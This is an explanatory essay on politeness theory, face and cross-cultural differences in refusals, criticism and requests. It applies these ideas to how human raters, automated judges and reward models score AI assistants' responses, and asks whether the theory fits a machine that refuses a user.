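# Politeness theory and cross-cultural pragmatics in judging the responses of AI assistants

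## What do linguists mean by politeness, face and indirectness?

Politeness theory is the part of linguistics that explains how people word things that could hurt, offend or burden someone else. It belongs to pragmatics, the study of how people use language in particular situations and how listeners work out what a speaker means. Cross-cultural pragmatics compares these habits across societies. Both subjects now matter for AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because assistants refuse requests, contradict people and criticize their work, and developers train them partly on people's opinions of their responses.

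Take a small case between two people. Ana asks Ben, a colleague, to read her forty-page report by tomorrow morning. Ben is not going to do it, and he could let her know in any of these ways:

- "No."
- "You write better than I do, you'll be fine without me. I can't do this one, but let's have lunch when it's in."
- "I'm really sorry, I'm afraid I may not be able to manage it by tomorrow."
- "I've got three deadlines of my own tonight."

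Ana ends up without a reader every time. After the bare "no", she knows that Ben has refused but may wonder what she has done to annoy him. In the second wording, Ben shows that he likes her and thinks well of her work. In the third, he treats her request as reasonable and himself as the one who falls short. In the fourth, Ana has to infer the refusal from a remark about deadlines, and Ben could later deny refusing. To account for these differences, linguists need to explain how Ana infers the refusal and why Ben would say more than "no".

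### How a listener gets from the words to the meaning

Most linguists start from *Logic and Conversation* (1975), by the philosopher Grice. In its first example, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. In Grice's strict sense, the speaker has *said* only these two things. The listener also infers something else, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person who might give in to temptation around money. Grice called this extra content an implicature.

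Grice argued that listeners can find implicatures because they presume the speaker is following what he named the Cooperative Principle, which is that a contribution should fit the accepted purpose of the conversation at that point. He divided the more specific maxims under this principle into four groups. The Quantity maxims are to give as much information as the exchange needs and no more. The Quality maxims are to avoid saying what one believes is false or lacks good evidence for. The only Relation maxim is to be relevant, and the Manner maxims cover being clear, brief and orderly.

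Ana can use Grice's steps to interpret Ben's remark about deadlines. Ben has told her about his evening, which does not directly answer her question. She has no reason to think he has stopped taking part in the conversation. His remark is relevant only if he thinks the deadlines will keep him from reading her report. He knows she can work this out, and he has done nothing to stop her from thinking it. So he has implicated that he won't read her report.

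Ben has declined to help, but he is still being cooperative in Grice's technical sense. In that sense, a refusal is cooperative as long as the speaker makes it intelligible as an answer, so a flat "no" easily qualifies. Davies (2000) argues that readers of Grice often confuse this technical sense with the everyday idea of cooperation.

Criticism can also be conveyed indirectly, without any negative words. Grice imagines a teacher writing a reference for a pupil who is applying for a philosophy job. The teacher writes only that the pupil's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The teacher must know more than that, and must know that the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy. The reader can only conclude this by knowing what such letters normally contain. Someone who had never seen one might take it for mild praise.

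Two features of implicatures matter for refusals. First, a speaker can cancel them. Ben could add "but send it over, I'll find an hour", which would withdraw the refusal without contradicting what he said. Grice makes this point about implicatures that a form of words normally carries, but it also holds for one-off hints. Second, implicatures can be indeterminate, because several explanations may fit the same remark. Ben's mention of his deadlines might mean "no", "ask me again tomorrow", or "I'll do it if you really need me to". Linguists call a message on record when the speaker makes the intention plain, and off record when the hearer must infer it and the speaker could deny it.

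Off-record speech differs from conventional indirectness, where habit has fixed the meaning of an indirect form. "Could you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability, but an English speaker hears a request at once, and anyone who answered "yes" and kept eating would be making a joke. Grice allowed that an implicature could become part of what an expression conventionally means, though he thought each such case needed special justification. "I'm afraid I can't" looks like a good candidate, since nobody hears fear in it and a speaker who says it has refused on record. A learner of English could easily mistake a fixed formula for a real hint, or the reverse.

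### Face

Ben's third wording is wasteful by Grice's standards. He uses fifteen words for a message that needs one, and he hedges about something he has already decided. Grice knew that his maxims didn't account for such wording. He mentioned "Be polite" as one of several further maxims that people observe, but set it aside. He had written his own maxims as if people talked only to exchange information as effectively as possible, a purpose he himself called too narrow.

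The extra words protect face, an idea that English borrowed from Chinese. The sociologist Goffman made it a technical term in a 1955 essay, reprinted in *Interaction Ritual* (1967). He wrote that people in any encounter act out a line, a pattern of words and behaviour that expresses how they see the situation and everyone in it, including themselves. Face is "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" through that line. When Ana asks her favour, she presents herself as someone whose report deserves a careful reading and who is close enough to Ben to ask. A clumsy refusal can discredit either claim.

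Face in this sense depends on other people. Goffman wrote that it is only "on loan" from society and can be withdrawn from anyone whose conduct does not deserve it. People lose face when the image they claim fails in public, and giving face means arranging for someone else to come off better than they otherwise would. He thought that two rules keep encounters running: people should show self-respect, and they should go to some lengths to spare the feelings of others. Together, these rules lead people to leave one another's lines unchallenged. Street sellers can exploit this, because a customer who does not want the goods may buy them anyway to save the seller from an embarrassing scene.

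Goffman described this truce as a "working" acceptance, in which people pay lip service to judgements they do not really share. He observed that two people can still disagree openly, as long as each does so in words that show respect for the other.

### Brown and Levinson's theory

In *Universals in language usage*, Brown and Levinson (1978) combined inference and face in a theory that most later work either uses or attacks. They compared three unrelated languages: Tamil in south India, the Mayan language Tzeltal in Chiapas, Mexico, and English in the United States and England. They found parallels in how speakers build polite utterances and proposed a single model to explain them. They intended the model to apply to every society, but other scholars dispute that it does. They republished the essay as a book, *Politeness* (1987), with a new introduction on the research it had prompted.

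In the model, a rational speaker has face, knows that the hearer has it too, and chooses words to achieve goals. Face has two parts. Positive face is the wish to be liked, approved of and taken seriously. Negative face is the wish to act freely and not be imposed upon, and "negative" implies no disapproval. Teaching material from Hong Kong Polytechnic University has an example of each. If I show you a story I wrote and you tell me it is bad, you hurt my positive face, because I will worry that you think less of me. If you ask me to send you a document by the end of the day, you hurt my negative face. I can say no, but I now have to choose, and refusing is harder than never having been asked.

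Both are face-threatening acts, which are things said or done that by their nature go against someone's face. A speaker considering such an act has five choices, and Ben's four wordings illustrate the first four.

1. **Say it baldly.** "No" is on record and does nothing to soften the blow. People speak this way in emergencies ("Watch out!"), in the middle of a shared task ("Pass me the hammer"), when the message serves the hearer's own interest, and when they don't much care about the hearer's face.
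2. **Say it with positive politeness.** Ben refuses on record but looks after Ana's wish to be liked. He praises her writing and proposes lunch. Jokes, in-group words such as "mate", and displays of agreement do similar work.
3. **Say it with negative politeness.** Ben refuses on record and keeps a respectful distance. He apologises, hedges with "may", and presumes nothing about how Ana will take it.
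4. **Say it off record.** Ben mentions his deadlines and leaves the inference to her.
5. **Don't say it.** For a criticism this just means keeping quiet. A refusal is more awkward, since Ana has asked and is waiting. Ben either reads the report after all or never replies, and she may well take the silence as a no.

The University of Southampton's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009) presents these choices as a decision tree. The speaker decides whether to do the act, then whether to do it on or off record, then whether to add redress, the theory's term for words that give face back to the hearer. The greater the threat, the higher-numbered the choice a rational speaker should make. Real refusals often mix the choices. For example, Ben could both apologise to Ana and praise her.

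Even careful people don't always hint, because hints take effort to decode and sometimes fail, and a speaker in a hurry has good reason to be blunt. Too much care can also backfire. If Ben apologises at length for not lending Ana a pen, she may start to wonder what is wrong, because his manner suggests a bigger threat than the one she saw.

Pinker, in *The evolutionary social psychology of off-record indirect speech acts*, objects that Grice's theory and Brown and Levinson's both assume that people in conversation always cooperate, although their goals can also conflict. Refusal is a natural example. Ana wants Ben to read her work, but he wants to keep his evening free. His hint spares her feelings, but it also suits him, because he can see how she reacts and, if she is furious, say he only meant he would be late with it. Ana cannot tell from the wording how much of the vagueness is for her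 benefit.

### The weight of a threat

Brown and Levinson proposed that a speaker sizes up a threat by adding three things together:

**W = D + P + R**

W is the weight of the face-threatening act. D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, and P is the hearer's power over the speaker. R is how large an imposition their culture considers this kind of act, relative to other acts. "Imposition" is an awkward word for Ben's refusal, since he is fending one off, so R here has to stand for how seriously people around him take that kind of refusal.

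Invented numbers on a scale from 1 (very little) to 10 (a great deal) show how the sum works. Suppose Ana is a close friend, so that D and P are both 1, and refusing to read her report has an R of 3. The weight is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. If Ben's employer makes the same request, D rises to 3 and P to 5 while R stays at 3, so the weight is 3 + 5 + 3 = 11. The theory predicts that Ben will move down the list of choices, perhaps from a cheerful "can't, sorry" to a long apology. If the employer refuses the same favour to Ben, the weight is 7, because D is the same in both directions but P drops to 1. Goffman quotes a cynical civil servant who makes the same point about power, saying that a junior clerk's feelings need no consideration when the public interest requires his removal, while those of the most senior officials are a principal element in the situation.

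The friend can still be harder to refuse. If Ana asks Ben to come with her to her father's funeral, and refusing ranks at 10, the weight is 1 + 1 + 10 = 12, a little above the 11 for turning down the employer's report.

That last comparison means very little, because the theory supplies no unit of measurement. Somebody else might reasonably score power from 2 to 20 instead of from 1 to 10. Every value of P would then double, the funeral would come to 13 and the employer's report to 16, and the order would flip even though nothing about Ben, Ana or the employer had changed. Researchers can still test a weaker prediction, that a speaker should become more careful when one of the three quantities goes up and the other two stay fixed. They cannot use the formula to determine whether a distant equal is harder to refuse than a close superior, and it is harder still to say what D and P would be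 when the speaker is a machine.

Circumstances can also remove a threat that the formula predicts. Dutt, Joshi and Rosé (2020), in *Keeping Up Appearances*, point out that a teacher who sets homework does not attack the students' negative face, even if they don't want to do it, because setting homework is the teacher's right and duty. Much the same should hold for refusals, so a pharmacist who won't sell a drug without a prescription does not insult customers who know the rule.

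### Whose face, and who pays

*On the Function of Hedging Devices in Negatively Polite Discourse* (Wilamová, 2005) lists refusal, disagreement and criticism as messages that an addressee may find face-threatening. But they threaten different aspects of face, and a single message can affect the face of both people in the conversation.

Dutt and colleagues studied online conversations in which one person tried to persuade a stranger to give part of their earnings from the task to the charity Save the Children. They had to decide whose face each utterance affected. An utterance could raise or attack the positive or negative face of the speaker or the hearer, which makes eight possible labels. Two of the researchers labelled 296 conversations this way.

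Dutt and colleagues class criticism and disagreement as attacks on the hearer's positive face, because criticism expresses a low opinion of something the hearer made or believes in, and disagreement suggests that the hearer is wrong. They class refusal as a defence of the *speaker's* negative face, because the person who says no is protecting their own freedom. A refusal can also damage the hearer's face, as when someone won't donate because they distrust the charity, which lowers the charity's standing. Dutt and colleagues also treat indifference to the hearer's wants as an attack on positive face, which may be why a bare "no" hurts even when the reason behind it is innocent.

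Refusals and attacks on the hearer's positive face were both more common in conversations that ended without a donation. Refusals made up about 12% of what potential donors said in those conversations, compared with 4% when they donated, and attacks made up about 11%, compared with 4%.

Advice threatens the hearer's negative face because it presses the hearer to act. Telling Ana "this argument doesn't work" threatens only her wish for approval, while telling her to "cut the whole third section" also imposes on how she spends her evening. A refusal with a recommendation ("I can't help with that, you should see a lawyer") also presses the hearer to act, even if the speaker added the recommendation to be kind.

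Mitigation is wording that softens any of these acts. It is rarely free, and the price depends on the device.

| Mitigation | Example | What it costs the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry, I can't." | Some positive face, since the speaker admits to falling short |
| Reason | "I have three deadlines." | Some privacy, and the hearer can now argue with the reason |
| Hedge | "The middle may be a little thin." | Force, since the hearer may not see how serious the problem is |
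| Praise first | "The opening is excellent, but..." | Credibility, if the hearer learns to wait for the "but" |
| Other help | "I could read the summary." | Some negative face, since the speaker is now committed |
| Hint | "Forty pages is quite long." | Certainty that the message arrived |

Reasons are the riskiest of these. Dutt and colleagues note that giving a reason sometimes softens non-compliance but doesn't change the fact of it. It also invites negotiation. If Ben cites his deadlines and Ana replies that Friday would be fine, he has to find a second reason or read the report. If he made up the deadlines, he has also broken Grice's maxim of Quality and risks losing more face than he would have by saying "no". Hedges are risky for the hearer too, since Ana may leave a badly broken section alone because Ben called it "a little thin".

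### How people judge an assistant's responses

These concepts describe what a speaker might do. To judge whether an assistant has done it well, we need a rater, a person who scores, ranks or labels the assistant's responses.

Scores place each response on a scale, such as from 1 for very rude to 7 for very polite. They are easy to average, but they can be distorted by response style, a rater's habit of using the scale in a certain way whatever is being rated. A rater who never uses the ends of the scale may give a 5 where another gives a 7. In a ranking, the rater puts two or more responses to the same request in order. This removes the effect of avoiding extremes but doesn't show how strong each preference is. Labels sort responses into categories, such as "refuses" and "complies", or the eight kinds of face act.

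Whichever method they use, researchers usually check whether raters agree. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Two raters who agree on 90% of items, where guessing would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Dutt and colleagues reached 0.85 on their face labels, which is high for such a subtle judgement. However, they had revised the labelling scheme five times, and both raters had helped to write the paper. The result shows that trained readers can apply the scheme consistently, but it isn't evidence that two strangers from different countries would see the same face threats.

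They also criticize how computer scientists usually study politeness, arguing that much earlier work reduced it to a rating or a choice between polite and impolite. Models trained on such data mainly learn explicit markers of courtesy or rudeness and miss the indirect ways of raising or attacking face. Grice's reference letter is courteous throughout, so such a model would probably classify it as polite.

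Human raters are slow and cost money, so researchers often use an automated judge instead. This is a language model that takes the request, the response and a set of instructions, then scores or labels the response. It can judge thousands of responses in the time a person needs for a few. Its judgments are useful to the extent that they match those of the people it replaces.

A reward model goes a step further, because its scores shape the assistant itself. Developers collect many pairs of responses with a note of which one the rater preferred, and train a model to give each response a number, r. A common method ties the numbers to the choices like this:

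**probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))**

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The developers then train the assistant to produce responses that score highly.

This process uses the rater's choice but not the reasons for it. Someone who prefers Ben's apology to his "no" may have liked the warmth or found the bare "no" unclear, and the data would look the same. The basic method also doesn't record who made the choice. Suppose half the raters come from a place where the apology is plainly the better answer, and half from a place where people find it evasive and want the "no". The choices split evenly, and the reward model gives both wordings the same score, even though every rater thought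 one was better.

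## How do norms of politeness and indirectness differ between cultures?

The best-known objections to Brown and Levinson's claim of universality came from scholars of Japanese, a language whose speakers have to mark their relationship to the listener even when nobody's face is at risk.

### The Japanese and Chinese objections

Pizziconi (2003), in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, recounts the linguist Matsumoto's example of the sentence "today is Saturday", which a Japanese speaker can end with *da*, *desu* or *degozaimasu*, depending on who is listening. The statement doesn't threaten anyone's face, so the speaker can't be choosing the ending to soften a threat. If politeness markers existed only to soften threats, every Japanese sentence would have to contain a threat, which Matsumoto found hard to believe.

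Yoshiko Matsumoto argued in 1988 that Brown and Levinson's theory fits Japanese poorly because Japanese speakers have a different idea of the person. They care less about being left alone than about their place in a group, she wrote, and they lose face when others see that they haven't understood the group's hierarchy. The wish to protect one's own territory seems "alien" to them. One of her examples is the greeting *doozo yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, which literally asks a new acquaintance to treat the speaker favourably. In Brown and Levinson's theory this request imposes on a stranger, but in Japanese it is polite.

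Ide called the general idea discernment (*wakimae* in Japanese), which means choosing the form that social norms prescribe for the ranks and roles of the people involved. She contrasted it with volition, where speakers pick strategies such as joking, hedging or seeking agreement for their own purposes. To tell someone "I'll go", a Japanese speaker must choose a humble verb with a formal ending (*mairimasu*), a neutral verb with a formal ending (*ikimasu*) or a neutral verb with a casual ending (*iku*), and each choice conveys something about the relationship. Hill, Ide and three co-authors argued in 1986 that discernment dominates in Japanese and volition in American English, although they thought speakers everywhere use both.

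Suppose Ben works in Tokyo and Ana is his section chief. He will use formal endings with her whether he is refusing to read her report, agreeing to read it or remarking on the rain. The endings show that he knows his position, but they don't soften a refusal, so he could turn her down in faultless formal Japanese and still be curt. To soften the refusal, he would have to add something else, such as an apology or a reason.

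Brown and Levinson counted offers and invitations as threats to the hearer's negative face, because they press the hearer to accept. Spencer-Oatey (2002), in *Managing rapport in talk*, reports Gu's argument that in Chinese these acts are normally polite in themselves. She adds that where people value involvement, failing to invite someone could be insulting. Gu proposed a separate set of maxims for Chinese, including a maxim of self-denigration, under which speakers lower themselves. Such norms can become outdated, and *Is Self-Denigration Polite or Impolite in Modern Chinese Interpersonal Interaction?* reconsiders whether this one still holds.

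Refusing an invitation can be a form of politeness. Leech and Larina (2014), in *Politeness: West and East*, describe a Chinese guest who declines an invitation two or three times out of modesty before accepting it, though they note that real exchanges are subtler and more variable. A British host usually stops after the second offer. If that host takes the Chinese guest's first "no" at face value, the guest misses a meal they meant to accept. Anyone judging the politeness of a refusal therefore first has to know whether it was meant as one.

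### How much of this can Brown and Levinson answer?

Their 1978 essay already allowed for much of this variation. They held that the principles of interaction are largely universal but that their application "differs systematically across cultures", and also between groups within a culture. In their formula, one society can give power more weight than another, or treat fewer acts as serious impositions. They also allowed other wants to override face. Blum-Kulka (1987) points out in *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests* that they expected sincere disapproval to threaten face less in a society with a norm of sincerity. A society where friends criticize each other bluntly therefore doesn't contradict their theory.

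If a researcher can use this flexibility to explain any pattern after the fact, by saying that the local value of R must be different, the theory predicts very little. For the theory to be useful, researchers need to measure the weights separately, before looking at how people speak.

Pizziconi offers a better defence, because she finds face-saving strategies in Japanese itself. In one of her examples, *Kimi wa hashagi-sugi da* flatly tells someone that they are getting carried away, while *Kimi, hashagi-sugi ja nai no* turns the criticism into something like "aren't you getting a bit carried away?" English speakers do much the same when they replace "John's plan is not good" with "I don't think John's plan is good". If personal territory were alien to Japanese speakers, it would be odd for them to soften their judgements of other people.

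Pizziconi also uses Ide's own work to argue against the strict version of discernment. In 1982, Ide described Japanese speakers who used honorifics, the forms that mark respect, to create temporary distance or to protect themselves from others, and who avoided them to produce other effects. These speakers are acting strategically, even within a system that obliges them to choose some form. Pizziconi accepts, though, that Brown and Levinson put too much weight on calculation and too little on fixed norms. She expects cultures to differ mainly in what counts as gaining or losing face, and in how openly people have to attend to it.

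Her position seems the most convincing of the three. Discernment explains verb endings and forms of address well, and Brown and Levinson had little to say about speakers who must choose one. But discernment doesn't explain why a Japanese speaker would rephrase a criticism as a question. Haugh and Kadar (2013) observe in *Understandings of Politeness* that Brown and Levinson's framework still has an unprecedented standing in the field, despite the charge of ethnocentric bias.

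### Maxims and rights

In 1983, Leech based his account of politeness on six maxims rather than on face: tact, generosity, approbation, modesty, agreement and sympathy. He later combined them into a single strategy of placing a high value on what belongs to the other person (their wants, qualities, opinions and feelings) and a low value on what belongs to oneself. All the unwelcome messages in this report go against this strategy. Refusing a request puts the speaker's wants first, criticism places a low value on the other person's qualities, and disagreement places a low value on their opinion.

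On this view, people in every culture follow the same strategy but give its parts different weights. Leech and Larina suggest that tact, meaning not imposing on others, ranks high in English-speaking societies, while modesty ranks higher in Japan and Korea. They describe a Korean postgraduate at a conference in Moscow who closed his talk by asking forgiveness for a humble and uninteresting presentation. The audience burst out laughing, because Russian speakers also value modesty, but not to that degree.

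Disagreement varies in a similar way. Leech and Larina report that Japanese speakers soften it even more than the British do, while Russians can in some situations tell someone "you are wrong" without causing offence. When Larina asked people how parents would advise their children, 91% of her Russian informants used an imperative, compared with 37% of the British ones. To Russians, wording that leaves the hearer a way out can even sound insincere. For example, an invitation that ends "please don't worry if you have other plans" may suggest that the host would rather the guest didn't come.

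Conventional indirectness is often misunderstood across cultures. Leech and Larina repeat the linguist Thomas's observation that when a teacher in a Russian classroom asked a student "would you like to read?", the answer was often "no, I wouldn't". The students meant no offence. They thought the teacher was asking what they preferred, whereas in an English classroom the question would have been a polite instruction.

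Leech also separated two senses of "polite". On an absolute scale, "could I possibly interrupt?" is more polite than "can I interrupt?", whoever says it. On a relative scale, politeness depends on whether the wording suits the occasion, so "could I possibly interrupt?" will probably sound sarcastic when said to relatives who are hogging the conversation. Comparisons between cultures are mostly about the relative scale, which a count of polite words cannot measure.

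In 1987, Brown and Levinson objected to maxims in general because, if a theorist may add a new one for every regularity, no observation can ever count against the theory. Putting all six maxims under one strategy partly answers this objection. But the cultural weights are still estimates, and Leech and Larina themselves call such generalizations over-simplifications at best.

Spencer-Oatey thinks that accounts based on face and on maxims are both incomplete. She studies rapport, or how well people are getting on, and argues that it depends on two separate concerns, face and "sociality rights", which are people's sense of what others owe them. To find out what bothers people in practice, she had 14 Chinese students in Britain record encounters that left them feeling noticeably good or bad about someone. Of the 73 incidents they reported, 59 involved other people, and 41 of those were negative.

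Some of the incidents the Chinese students described were clearly about face. One student felt terrible when the French classmate he had to work with asked the teacher for another partner, because he thought she looked down on him for his English. Other incidents were about rights. When a flatmate threw away a student's new dishcloth and offered to buy another, she refused because she felt that only she had the right to decide what happened to her things, which she called a matter of "a person's independence". Fourteen students can't represent China, and Spencer-Oatey did not claim that they could, but the dishcloth incident doesn't fit well with the idea that only Westerners care about their own territory.

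In *(Im)Politeness, Face and Perceptions of Rapport* (2005), Spencer-Oatey added a third element, what people want from a particular conversation. Culpeper, Marti and colleagues then applied her framework to 500 impolite events reported by students in England, China, Finland, Germany and Turkey, and found that it generally accounted for them well.

If Ana was entitled to Ben's help, his refusal wrongs her however softly he words it, whereas if she was only asking a favour, it just disappoints her. Societies differ in what they think people are entitled to. Leech and Larina cite a Korean writer who explains that Koreans don't speak of parents "giving advice" to their children, because the phrase implies that the children may decline it.

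### Requests

To compare cultures properly, researchers need to put many people in the same situation. The largest early attempt was the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, which Blum-Kulka, House, Kasper and colleagues ran in the 1980s. It covered requests and apologies in American, Australian and British English, Canadian French, Danish, German, Hebrew and Russian, and the team later added Argentinian Spanish. Its method shaped most later studies of refusals, which the project itself did not cover.

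The researchers used a discourse-completion test, a written dialogue with a gap for the participant to fill. In one item, a student has left the shared kitchen in a mess, and a flatmate needs it because guests are coming to dinner. The participant writes what the flatmate says, and a printed reply shows that the student agrees to clean up. The researchers sorted the requests into nine levels of directness, from a plain imperative ("clean up the kitchen") to a mild hint. They grouped these levels into direct forms, conventionally indirect forms and hints.

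Blum-Kulka and House compared five languages in 1989 and found that conventional indirectness was the most common choice in all of them. Speakers of Argentinian Spanish and Hebrew used direct forms most often, speakers of Australian English used them least often, and speakers of German and Canadian French fell in between.

A test like this gives everyone the same situation, which recordings of real life almost never do. But participants write what they *think* they would say, without tone of voice or pauses, and they don't risk annoying a real flatmate. The printed reply also fixes the outcome in advance, so they never have to deal with an argument.

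Blum-Kulka tested whether people find more indirect requests more polite, as the order of Brown and Levinson's choices implies. She described a situation to speakers of Hebrew and English and asked them to rate several wordings of a request for indirectness and politeness. Hints were rated the most indirect, at 7.1 in Hebrew and 6.4 in English. Both groups rated conventionally indirect requests the most polite, although these scored only 3.0 and 2.7 for indirectness, close to the direct end of the scale.

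Blum-Kulka argues that the most polite request looks indirect but doesn't make the listener work out what it means. Someone who asks "Could you clean up the kitchen?" acknowledges that the listener might not want to, while keeping the request obvious. Someone who only hints, by remarking on the state of the sink, leaves the listener to guess. Israeli raters gave hints particularly low marks for politeness. Blum-Kulka thought a cultural norm might explain this, such as the norm of sincerity that Brown and Levinson had allowed for.

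She tested requests, so her result doesn't show how people judge refusals. When a hinted request fails, the speaker is left with a dirty kitchen, but a hearer who misses a hinted refusal goes on waiting for help that isn't coming. If anything, this should count more heavily against hints in refusals, but that is an inference she didn't test.

### Refusals

*Pragmatic Transfer in ESL Refusals* (Beebe, Takahashi and Uliss-Weltz, 1990) applied the completion method to refusals. The 60 participants were 20 Japanese people writing in Japanese, 20 Japanese people writing in English and 20 Americans writing in English. Each person refused three requests, three invitations, three offers and three suggestions. In each set, one came from someone of higher status, one from an equal and one from someone of lower status. The researchers then divided each refusal into parts, such as an apology, an excuse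 or a statement of goodwill, and compared which parts people used and in what order.

When they refused a request, Americans typically expressed goodwill, then regret, and then gave an excuse. An invented example is "I'd love to help, but I'm sorry, I'm taking my son to the dentist at four". Japanese participants tended to start with the apology and then give an excuse. Their excuses were also vaguer, such as "I'm sorry, I have something to do". Japanese participants refused people of higher and lower status differently, and were more likely to leave out the apology with someone of lower status. The Americans distinguished more between equals and everyone else.

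An American may take the vague excuse for a brush-off. The dentist appointment sounds candid to an American, but someone who expects a simple apology may wonder why they are hearing about it. The Japanese participants who wrote in English largely kept the Japanese order and the vague excuses, so they could give the wrong impression even in correct English. The study had 20 people in each group and collected answers on paper, so it is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how large it is.

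How people *judge* refusals is a separate matter from how they phrase them, and it is closer to what happens when raters score an assistant. Tajeddin and Rassaei Moqadam (2023), in *Perception of impoliteness in refusal and response to it by native speakers*, showed eight refusals to 90 native speakers of English and 120 native speakers of Persian. Participants imagined that they were on the receiving end and scored each refusal from 1 ("not impolite at all") to 5 ("totally impolite"). Three of the refusals separated the groups:

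| Refusal | English speakers' mean | Persian speakers' mean |
|---|---|---|
| A boss turns down a promotion: "I would never dare to ask" after only three years | 4.19 | 2.71 |
| A father rejects an apology for a broken vase | 3.50 | 2.14 |
| A waiter rejects a customer's apology for a ruined shirt | 4.10 | 3.15 |
| The other five | 1.02 to 2.55 | 1.12 to 2.56 |

On each of the other five, the two means are within 0.2 of each other, so English speakers found only the harsh refusals ruder than the other group did.

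Tajeddin and Rassaei Moqadam explain the scores for the boss and the father by *ru-dar-bayesti*, a respectful distance that Persian speakers feel towards people of higher standing and that is associated with ta'arof, or ritual politeness. If a boss is entitled to be blunt, his or her bluntness is less insulting. The order of the scores supports this explanation. Persian speakers rated the waiter, who ranks below the customer, clearly ruder than the boss, while English speakers rated the two almost equally. A general reluctance to give high scores could lower all of the Persian means, but it wouldn't by itself change which refusal was rated worst.

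The study still has serious weaknesses. Tajeddin and Rassaei Moqadam report no significance tests, although the three gaps are about five to nine times their standard errors and so are unlikely to be due to chance. The recruitment is more worrying. The English speakers answered online through Facebook and LinkedIn and were 39 years old on average. The Persian speakers filled in paper forms handed out through friends and colleagues and were 26 on average. In any country, people of 26 and 39 may well feel differently about fathers and bosses.

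The scale also puts "a little impolite" at 2 and "neither polite nor impolite" at 3, so a higher number doesn't always mean a ruder refusal. Tajeddin and Rassaei Moqadam call 3.5 the midpoint of this 1-to-5 scale, and so conclude that Persian speakers found none of the refusals impolite. But the midpoint is 3, and the waiter's refusal scored above it. They analysed replies only to refusals that scored at least 3.5, which excluded the Persian replies, so their claim that English speakers hit back in more varied ways than Persian speakers is hard to accept.

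One English speaker's reply shows why raters' own judgements are useful. He answered the boss's refusal with "Ok. I understand. Thank you for your time", but noted that he would be cursing in his head. Anyone who read only the conversation would conclude that he had taken the refusal well.

### High-context and low-context cultures

Outside linguistics, people usually explain these differences with a distinction that the anthropologist Edward Hall made in *Beyond Culture* (1976). In high-context communication, most of the meaning lies in the situation and in what the participants already know, while in low-context communication most of it is in the words. Hall contrasted twins who grew up together, who need very few words, with two lawyers in a courtroom, who have to spell everything out. He also applied the distinction to whole cultures, placing Japan towards the high end and the German-speaking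 Swiss towards the low end.

This distinction predicts that a high-context speaker will refuse by hesitating, changing the subject or mentioning a difficulty, and will expect the listener to notice, while a low-context speaker will refuse explicitly and probably explain why. Each can misread the other. If Ben only mentions his deadlines, a low-context Ana might keep waiting for an answer he has already given. If he says "I can't do this one", a high-context Ana might find the refusal needlessly harsh.

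A refusal that sounds like a hint to an outsider may be plain to insiders. A Japanese speaker who calls a proposal "a little difficult" is often refusing it with a formula as conventional as the English "I'm afraid I can't". In Brown and Levinson's terms, that refusal is on record. Counting it as a hint would mistake an outsider's difficulty in understanding for a wish by the speaker to be vague.

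The country rankings are the weakest part of Hall's work. He drew them from observation and interviews, and did not publish a measure that others could use to check where a country belongs. Cardon (2008), in *A Critique of Hall's Contexting Model*, reviewed 224 articles on business and technical communication. Hall's was the theory that they cited most on intercultural matters, yet few researchers had tested its claims, and those who did often failed to confirm them, particularly the ones about directness. Kittler, Rygl and Mackinnon (2011) reached a similar verdict on the country classifications in *Beyond Culture or Beyond Control?*

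Some of the evidence for the supposed contrast between Japanese indirectness and American directness is weak. Rose reports that scholars had cited Japanese proverbs to support it. One of them is "speech is silver, but silence is golden", which English speakers also have. Rose mainly objects that a simple contrast between two countries leads people to overlook the directness and indirectness within each.

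The refusal studies show differences within cultures as well as between them. In the Persian and English comparison, individual scores for the boss, the father and the waiter ranged from 1 to 5 in both groups. For the waiter, the standard deviation within each group (1.28 for English speakers and 1.48 for Persian speakers) was larger than the gap of 0.95 between their averages, so a rater's first language would be a poor guide to how that person felt about the waiter. In the work of Beebe and her colleagues, the same Japanese speaker might apologise to a superior but not to a subordinate, so even one person has no single level of politeness.

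Hall's distinction between high- and low-context communication still works for individual messages. Twins leave more unsaid than opposing lawyers do, whether in Osaka or Zurich, and a listener who lacks the shared background will miss things. Claims about differences between groups also hold up, provided they specify the act and the relationship. There is reasonable evidence that Japanese speakers gave vaguer excuses than Americans in a written test, and that Persian speakers in one sample took less offence at a blunt boss. That evidence doesn't support generalizations such as "the Japanese are indirect" or "Persian speakers don't mind rudeness".

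## Does politeness theory apply when the speaker is a machine?

Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant to fill gaps in her report's data with invented survey figures, and it refuses. Brown and Levinson's theory describes two people who each have face to lose, and who protect each other's face partly because each can damage the other's. Ana's colleague Ben would soften his refusal because she might think less of him or refuse him a favour later. An assistant has no reputation among colleagues and won't need favours from her. If it has no face, the theory can't explain why it would soften a refusal, and Ana loses her usual reason for taking a gentle refusal as a sign of respect.

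This objection is serious, but it combines several separate questions. A machine might threaten Ana's face without having face of its own. Whether or not it threatens her face, she might expect it to talk like a person, or she might find it ridiculous when it does.

### Can a machine threaten the user's face?

A refusal stops Ana from doing what she wanted, whether it comes from a person or a machine. A locked door can stop her too, but it doesn't insult her. To take offence, she has to hear a judgement in the refusal, for example that she is the sort of person who fakes data. Goffman's account gives some reason to doubt that a machine can pass such a judgement, since he describes face as on loan from society, and a machine isn't obviously a member of society. Still, Ana can learn from an assistant's remarks what other people will think. If it points out that her third section contradicts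 her second, she can expect her boss to notice as well.

In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) argue that a robot that rejects a command on moral grounds threatens the positive face of the person who gave it, because the rejection expresses disapproval of what that person wanted. They assume that the robot itself has no face needs, which lets them apply politeness theory to the person's face without settling whether a robot can have face.

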